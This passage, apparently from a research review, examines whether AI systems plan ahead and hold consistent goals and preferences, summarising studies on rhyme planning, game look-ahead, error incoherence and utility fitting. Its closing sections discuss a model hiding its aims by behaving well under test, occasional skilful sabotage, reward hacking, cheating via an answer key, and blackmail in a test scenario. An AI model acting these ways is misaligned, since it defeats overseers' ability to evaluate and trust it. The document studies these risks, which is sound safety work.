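Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. The search itself also seems to rely partly on rules of thumb. In the same kind of network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found that moving the agent by one square sometimes changed which plan it chose, for reasons unrelated to the best solution.

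### Planning for a rhyme

Language models write one word or part of a word at a time, so a rhyme tests whether they prepare for a later word. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes how the model's activations represented "rabbit" before it wrote the word. Changing that representation changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. The plan covered one line of verse, so the result doesn't show planning over a whole conversation or task.

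Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to predict the next word after "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", a model must already represent "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right. When models failed, multiplying their "accountant" activations by five greatly improved their answers, even in mid-sized models.

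The same models planned much less in rhyming couplets. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a different rhyme, the larger models ended the line with that rhyme about 40 percent of the time. Without this change, the largest rhymed correctly about 60 percent of the time. But the models rarely prepared the line for the new rhyme. The words they wrote before it made it no more likely than the original words did.

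Size alone doesn't produce this kind of planning. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a line that called for another rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63 percent of the time, but the rest hardly ever did, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. The test used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63 percent is imprecise, but the gap between the models is large.

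Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so models acquire it only after exhausting simpler ways to improve. Ordinary pretraining may also do little to reward planning. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text still supplies the word, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning might reward planning more, because models then continue from their own output. These hypotheses could explain why models rely on rules of thumb, even if noise isn't the cause.

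### Written look-ahead that doesn't affect the move

Reasoning models write out long deliberations before they answer, often including moves and replies several steps ahead. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this look-ahead affects what the models do. They had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, and analysed 9,696 reasoning texts from the 14 models whose full reasoning was available.

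More search went with more wins. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, considered more moves and won more often when the researchers set it to a higher reasoning effort. But the benefit came from considering more candidate moves. Once the researchers accounted for that, looking further ahead didn't predict winning. On average, the models' deepest look-ahead was 1.8 moves, counting each player's turn as one, while earlier work had estimated 4 to 6 for people. (That work inferred people's look-ahead from their moves, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.)

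Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each model's choice from its written reasoning. One formula passed the values of later positions back to the first move, as a chess program does. Another used only the position right after the first move. The short-sighted formula predicted better for every model they fitted. In the 1,748 cases where only one formula was right, it was the short-sighted one 1,236 times.

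For three models, the researchers also deleted parts of the reasoning and asked for the move again. Deleting the final decision and everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32 to 60 percent of turns. Restoring only the text about the move's immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5 and 4.5 percent. Also restoring the deeper look-ahead lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

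The written look-ahead therefore had almost no effect on the choice. A model might still evaluate later positions in its activations without writing anything down, which this experiment can't detect. The experiment also covers only one game and leaves out proprietary models, because only summaries of their reasoning are available.

Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring distant positions may be sensible if the model's predictions of them are unreliable. Jiang and colleagues made the same argument for using shorter planning horizons with inaccurate models. But Chen and colleagues didn't vary how reliable the predictions were, and their other explanations also fit the results. For instance, the network may be unable to pass values back through a long text, or it may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead.

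A similar gap appears in games where players have to infer hidden facts. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that language models' activations contain beliefs about these facts, but that changing the beliefs only weakly affects what the models do.

### What reinforcement learning changes

In Nagar and Tan's tic-tac-toe experiment, reinforcement learning raised the share of best moves to between 27 and 76 percent, depending on the model and setup. Untrained models that had to use the same answer format chose the best move at most 8 percent of the time. Yet probes of the models' activations were no better after training at detecting whether a player had to block or could force a win, or whether two boards were rotations or mirror images of each other. The trained models chose corresponding moves on such boards only about 57 percent of the time.

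In the best model, different information came to dominate the middle layers. The game's progress became much more prominent there, although it was already easy to read from the prompt. The choice of move depended on later layers. With one of these layers patched from a board with a different best move, the model chose that move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without a patch and 12 with a patch from an unrelated board.

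Nagar and Tan conclude that the models improved by relying more on cues in the prompt. Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Nagar and Tan also read the activations before the models began to write their reasoning, so they would have missed any search during the writing. Reinforcement learning also produced the Sokoban planner, so it doesn't always favour rules of thumb. The Sokoban network repeats its computation several times before each move, and a careless move in the game can make the puzzle unsolvable. Both features may make search easier to learn and more valuable.

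### An experiment with noise

Only one of these studies, *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026), varied noise. It trained a controller to choose repeatedly during a task between a fast, reactive network and a slower planner. The tasks included mazes, box-pushing and steering a robot arm around obstacles.

Without noise, the controller used the fast network for about 45 percent of its choices. With a little noise in the actions (a 10 percent chance of a random step in the grid-based tasks), this rose to about 70 percent, and the share of long plans fell from about 20 percent to about 5 percent. But when the noise tripled, the controller used the fast network slightly less and short and medium plans slightly more.

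In this setup, noise shifted choices from planning to reacting. But the system carried out every plan to the end without observing its surroundings again, which makes noise especially harmful to long plans. Noise would do less harm to a planner that reconsidered after each step. Labiosa and Hanna supplied both the fast network and the planner ready-made, so the experiment shows how a system chooses between them, not whether a network trained under noise develops rules of thumb or search internally.

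Habit also replaced planning in another experiment, without any increase in noise. The fast network kept learning to copy the planner's actions, and the controller eventually stopped using the planner.

### Look-ahead without a lasting goal

Even clear evidence that a system looks ahead is weak evidence that it has a stable goal. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied takes only the current position as input and carries nothing over to its next move. It can look ahead to a checkmate, but it has to find the plan again each turn. Over a whole game, it seems to pursue victory because the same network responds to each new position. The experiment doesn't show that it would pursue any goal outside chess.

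Rules of thumb can look as purposeful as search. On an ordinary trip, the taxi model's directions would keep the car heading for the destination, so a passenger couldn't tell that the model's map was incoherent until a road was closed.

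## How consistent are the choices of current models?

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times, or ask it related questions, and check whether the answers fit together. Some studies test whether the model makes the same mistake each time, and others test whether its preferences fit a single ranking. A model can have either kind of consistency without the other, though people often confuse them. It could rank every pair of outcomes consistently and still give a different wrong answer each time it tried the same physics problem. It could also repeat the same wrong answer every time while preferring Anna to Ben, Ben to Cara and Cara to Anna. Only the consistency of its preferences bears directly on whether a model is a coherent maximizer.

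### Variance as a share of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the consistency of mistakes. The study grew out of Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory, and Sohl-Dickstein is one of its authors. The researchers ran each model repeatedly on the same questions, split its error into squared bias and variance, and defined error incoherence as

total variance / (total squared bias + total variance)

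Suppose a model writes a program and 100 automatic tests check it. If the program fails a test in a share f of the model's runs, that test contributes f² to the squared bias and f × (1 − f) to the variance, which add up to f. Three models might compare like this:

| What the model gets wrong | Average failure rate | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| The same 10 tests in every run | 10% | 0 |
| Each test in one run out of 10 | 10% | 0.9 |
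| Each test in one run out of 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.999 |

The top two models fail equally often, but only the failures of the first are predictable.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on advanced science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

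On all these tasks, error incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example for its unusually high variance.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error incoherence was substantially higher in the half with longer reasoning. Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, slightly lowered error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much weaker than the difference between the halves.

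Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard MMLU questions. Their error incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Error incoherence can rise even when a model becomes less erratic, because it measures variance as a share of total error. If squared bias falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and variance falls from 0.2 to 0.1, total error drops by more than half, but error incoherence rises from 50 to 67 percent.

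Hägele and colleagues also collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. If variance initially made up three quarters of the error, averaging 32 answers would reduce it to about 9 percent of the remaining error. Averaging is harder when a model acts in the world, because it usually can't undo one attempt and try again.

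### Small networks that imitate an optimizer

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a simple optimization program, which searched for the lowest point of a function of four variables by moving downhill in steps of fixed length. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned to predict each step from the current position. The researchers then tested whether the networks could find the lowest point on their own, taking 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting positions.

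Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If large AI systems develop the same way, a powerful but imperfect system would be more likely to pursue the right goal erratically than the wrong goal steadily.

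That is a lot to infer from this experiment. The networks always chose their most probable output, so the variance came from the different starting positions, not from repeated attempts at the same problem. Like language models in ordinary pretraining, the networks also had no practice continuing from their own mistakes, which reinforcement learning would have given them.

### Objections to the measure

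Critics pointed out that error incoherence does not measure how large the error is. The third model in the table passes 99.9 percent of tests, but its few errors are almost entirely "incoherent". A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question has an error incoherence of zero.

The question itself may also explain why answers to it vary more after long reasoning than after short reasoning. On some questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one option, while longer arguments can support several. Answers would then vary more after long reasoning even if it doesn't make the model less stable.

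A more basic objection is that wrong answers to science questions reveal little about goals. A model may choose the same wrong answer every time because it lacks some knowledge, and the small networks missed the lowest point because they lacked skill. Neither case resembles a capable system pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend. Inconsistent choices can also serve a goal, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to choose at random.

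The researchers accepted part of this criticism. They agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that their first summary had overstated the implications. They revised the summary to say that they measure only the share of error due to variance. They defended measuring that share separately from the total error, arguing that developers work hard to reduce the total but don't try to control how it divides into bias and variance. They also expected trends measured across models to predict future failures better than thought experiments do.

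The researchers and their critics also disagreed about a model that hides its aims. The researchers said such a model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended, which would show up as bias. But if the model behaved well whenever it suspected a test, its measured errors would provide no evidence of its aims.

### Preferences that fit a utility function

The best-known evidence that language models have consistent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two they preferred, requiring them to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and combined the answers.

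They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Their statistical model treats the utility of an outcome x as a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and predicts that a language model will choose x over y with probability

Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ is the bell-curve share from the well example. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the better one 84 percent of the time.

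The fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25 percent if every choice were a coin toss. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

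Some of the preferences were ones no developer would want. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

These results are evidence of transitive preferences and of consistency across gambles, but weaker evidence of completeness, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't indicate that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues used the models' growing decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness, but a model can decide firmly when forced to without having had a prior preference.

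### Making one option better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether such preferences carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by varying a single property. A set about an illness, for instance, might range from a slight improvement to a full recovery. After checks by people and another model, 100 of these sets of seven remained.

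Each model chose 20 times between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, with the order of the options reversed half the time. As the versions improve, a consistent model should never become less likely to choose them over the same statement. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which this held across all seven steps.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
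| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Consistency didn't rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4-Mini was more consistent than the larger GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model that doesn't produce separate reasoning, scored 60.0 percent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the output of larger ones may make the small ones more consistent, but they didn't test this.

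Reasoning raised the score in five of the six models, with GLM-4.5-Hybrid the exception. It helped all three GPT-5.4 models considerably, and the smallest of them scored higher with reasoning than the largest did without it.

When GPT-5.4 with reasoning directly compared two versions from the same ladder, it chose the better one 99.4 percent of the time, so the failures don't seem to come from confusion about which version is better. It was inconsistent when it compared those versions with something else.

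The scoring is very strict, however. Suppose a model is offered each of the ladder's seven versions of an option 20 times and, from worst to best, chooses them 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15 and 18 times. It clearly tends to choose the option more often as it improves, but it fails because the fifth count is one lower than the fourth. A model passes if it rejects all seven versions every time, even though improving the option has no effect on its choices. The score therefore depends partly on how decisive a model is. GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning showed a statistically significant trend in 86.1 percent of comparisons but passed the strict test in only 25.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but showed a significant trend in only 58.0 percent.

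### Why the tests disagree

The studies disagree partly because they count success differently. Mazeika and colleagues checked predictions of individual choices, whereas a model fails a whole six-step ladder if it gets one step wrong. If the steps were independent, a model that got each one right 92 percent of the time would pass about 60 percent of the ladders. GPT-5.4-Mini's pass rate of 74.3 percent would correspond to about 95 percent per step, and GPT-5.4's 58.6 percent to about 91 percent. The results are therefore closer than they look from the headline figures.

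The comparisons also differ in difficulty. Many pairs in a varied list of 500 outcomes are easy to rank, such as receiving a kayak and an asteroid hitting the Earth. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together by design, so small fluctuations are more likely to reverse their order. A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes also doesn't have to predict what would happen if one of them improved.

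Neither point fully explains why one study found steady gains with scale and the other didn't. Mazeika and colleagues compared models over a very wide range of ability, while Ajayi and colleagues' clearest comparison involved three related models. Consistency might improve greatly between weak and competent models and then level off. The strict scoring could also hide a gain, because a model's score depends on how decisive it is.

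Averaging can make choices look more consistent than they are. Suppose a model's preferences between three options depend on the order in which they appear:

| Preference | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| B over C | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| A over C | 20% | 90% | 55% |

In the original order, the model usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the reversed order, it usually prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. But averaging over the two orders gives a consistent ranking, with A first, B second and C third.

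In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. They used scenarios at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices followed a single ranking at least half the time for every pair. In only 8 sets did they follow one at least 90 percent of the time for every pair.

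When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the sets it came from. Different scenarios might justify different rankings, but the order of presentation shouldn't matter. Reversing that order changed the ranking, or the way the choices contradicted it, in 26 of 30 cases. These results come from the first word of each answer, before any reasoning, so they don't show how the models would choose after deliberating.

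Averaging over both orders makes sense if a model has one ranking but also tends to favour whichever option comes first, because averaging cancels out that tendency. Mazeika and colleagues took this approach and found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar across languages, wordings and labels for the options. But a user sees only one order at a time, so the average may not describe any choice the model makes.

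The wording of a question can have a similar effect. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reexamined an apparent difference between GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning models on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever sacrifices one person to save several. The original prompt asked for advice and referred to the problem by name. When the prompt did neither, GPT-4o chose the utilitarian answer 99 to 100 percent of the time, as the reasoning models did.

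### One ranking or several

Averaging over prompts doesn't explain every cycle. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to compare cities, isotopes, jokes and the potential victims of a runaway car. In one case, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Inconsistencies remained even with the prompt and the order fixed.

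One proposed explanation is that a model draws on several rankings, each internally consistent, and that combining them creates cycles, as majority voting can. Using several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than using one. The number needed varied greatly by model and task. For the moral dilemmas, one was enough for Gemma 4 31B, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. For jokes, Gemma 4 needed about three. Estimates as high as five are less reliable, because the method recovered five rankings less accurately than four in tests on artificial data.

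Chawla and colleagues say that no single ranking with random noise could explain the inconsistencies. Their test requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as either of those happens. But Mazeika and colleagues use a model that can break this rule, because it lets the amount of noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. B then beats C almost every time, but A beats C only 75 percent of the time. Unequal noise can't explain real cycles, though, because in this model the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

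Choices can also fit a single ranking and still contradict each other on how much better one option is than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked how much that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If the person would pay at most $180 for one hotel and $150 for another, and both charge $120, the first could raise its price by $30 before the person was indifferent between them. When the researchers asked about such price changes directly, the models' answers often didn't match their separate valuations. Averaging repeated answers didn't remove the mismatch. However, the models were judging on someone else's behalf, so the results may reflect their skill at valuing things more than their own preferences.

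### Preferences without incentives

Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied Mazeika and colleagues' method to seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

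Judges who didn't know which outcome had been promised preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better entries, since those written under instructions that stressed the importance of doing well won 76.8 percent of the time.

One explanation is that the models treated the sponsor as fictional. But they didn't ignore the promised outcomes entirely, because entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with entries written with no promised outcome. The models' rankings seem to be a better guide to how they answer questions about outcomes than to what they work towards. The experiment covers only short writing tasks, so it doesn't rule out that preferences matter more when an agent chooses between plans.

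### Accidents and wrong goals

These measurements may not describe the systems now in use, particularly on long tasks, where models have improved quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced all their models in these studies with newer ones. Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025, and Mazeika and colleagues' results are older still. Even the more recent GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are no longer the companies' best models.

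If this pattern of errors continues, Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that tries to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the plant melts down. Someone worried about such accidents would invest in monitoring, backups and ways to stop a process safely, as well as in identifying a system's goals.

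Bias can arise because a model misses its training objective or because the objective itself differs from what the developers intended. As a model improves, its variance and its distance from the training objective should both shrink, but bias from a badly chosen objective will remain. The researchers therefore don't conclude that consistent failures will disappear, and they recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted. The tasks they measured had clear correct answers, so bias from a badly chosen objective was largely absent.

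Critics do not find inconsistency reassuring, partly because a model that behaves inconsistently between runs can still act consistently within one. If a model does its job properly in 99 runs out of 100 and skilfully sabotages it in the other, 99 percent of its error is variance by the formula used for the software tests. But it would sabotage 10,000 runs in a million, and each act of sabotage could be a well-planned pursuit of a harmful goal.

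Developers are also trying to build systems that can work towards a goal for days. A system that loses track of its goal is less dangerous but also less useful, so developers have a strong reason to fix this. Some fixes, such as averaging several answers, would remove only random errors and leave a consistent wrong goal in place. A capable enough system could also cause great harm even if it wasted much of its effort on conflicting goals.

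Inconsistent failures are still mildly reassuring. A generally competent model with a fixed wrong goal that it didn't hide should tend to fail in the same direction, so scattered failures are some evidence that the tested models are not like that. The evidence is weak because most of the tests could not have revealed such a goal.

Some failures that look random may be predictable from what happened earlier. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) found that repeatedly rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers made it more likely to break rules, including by raising the rate at which it looked at an answer key by 38 percentage points. The paper also cites an experiment in which strengthening a pattern linked to desperation in a model's activations raised its rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 22 to 72 percent. An evaluator who ignored these conditions might attribute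 the variation in behavior to chance.
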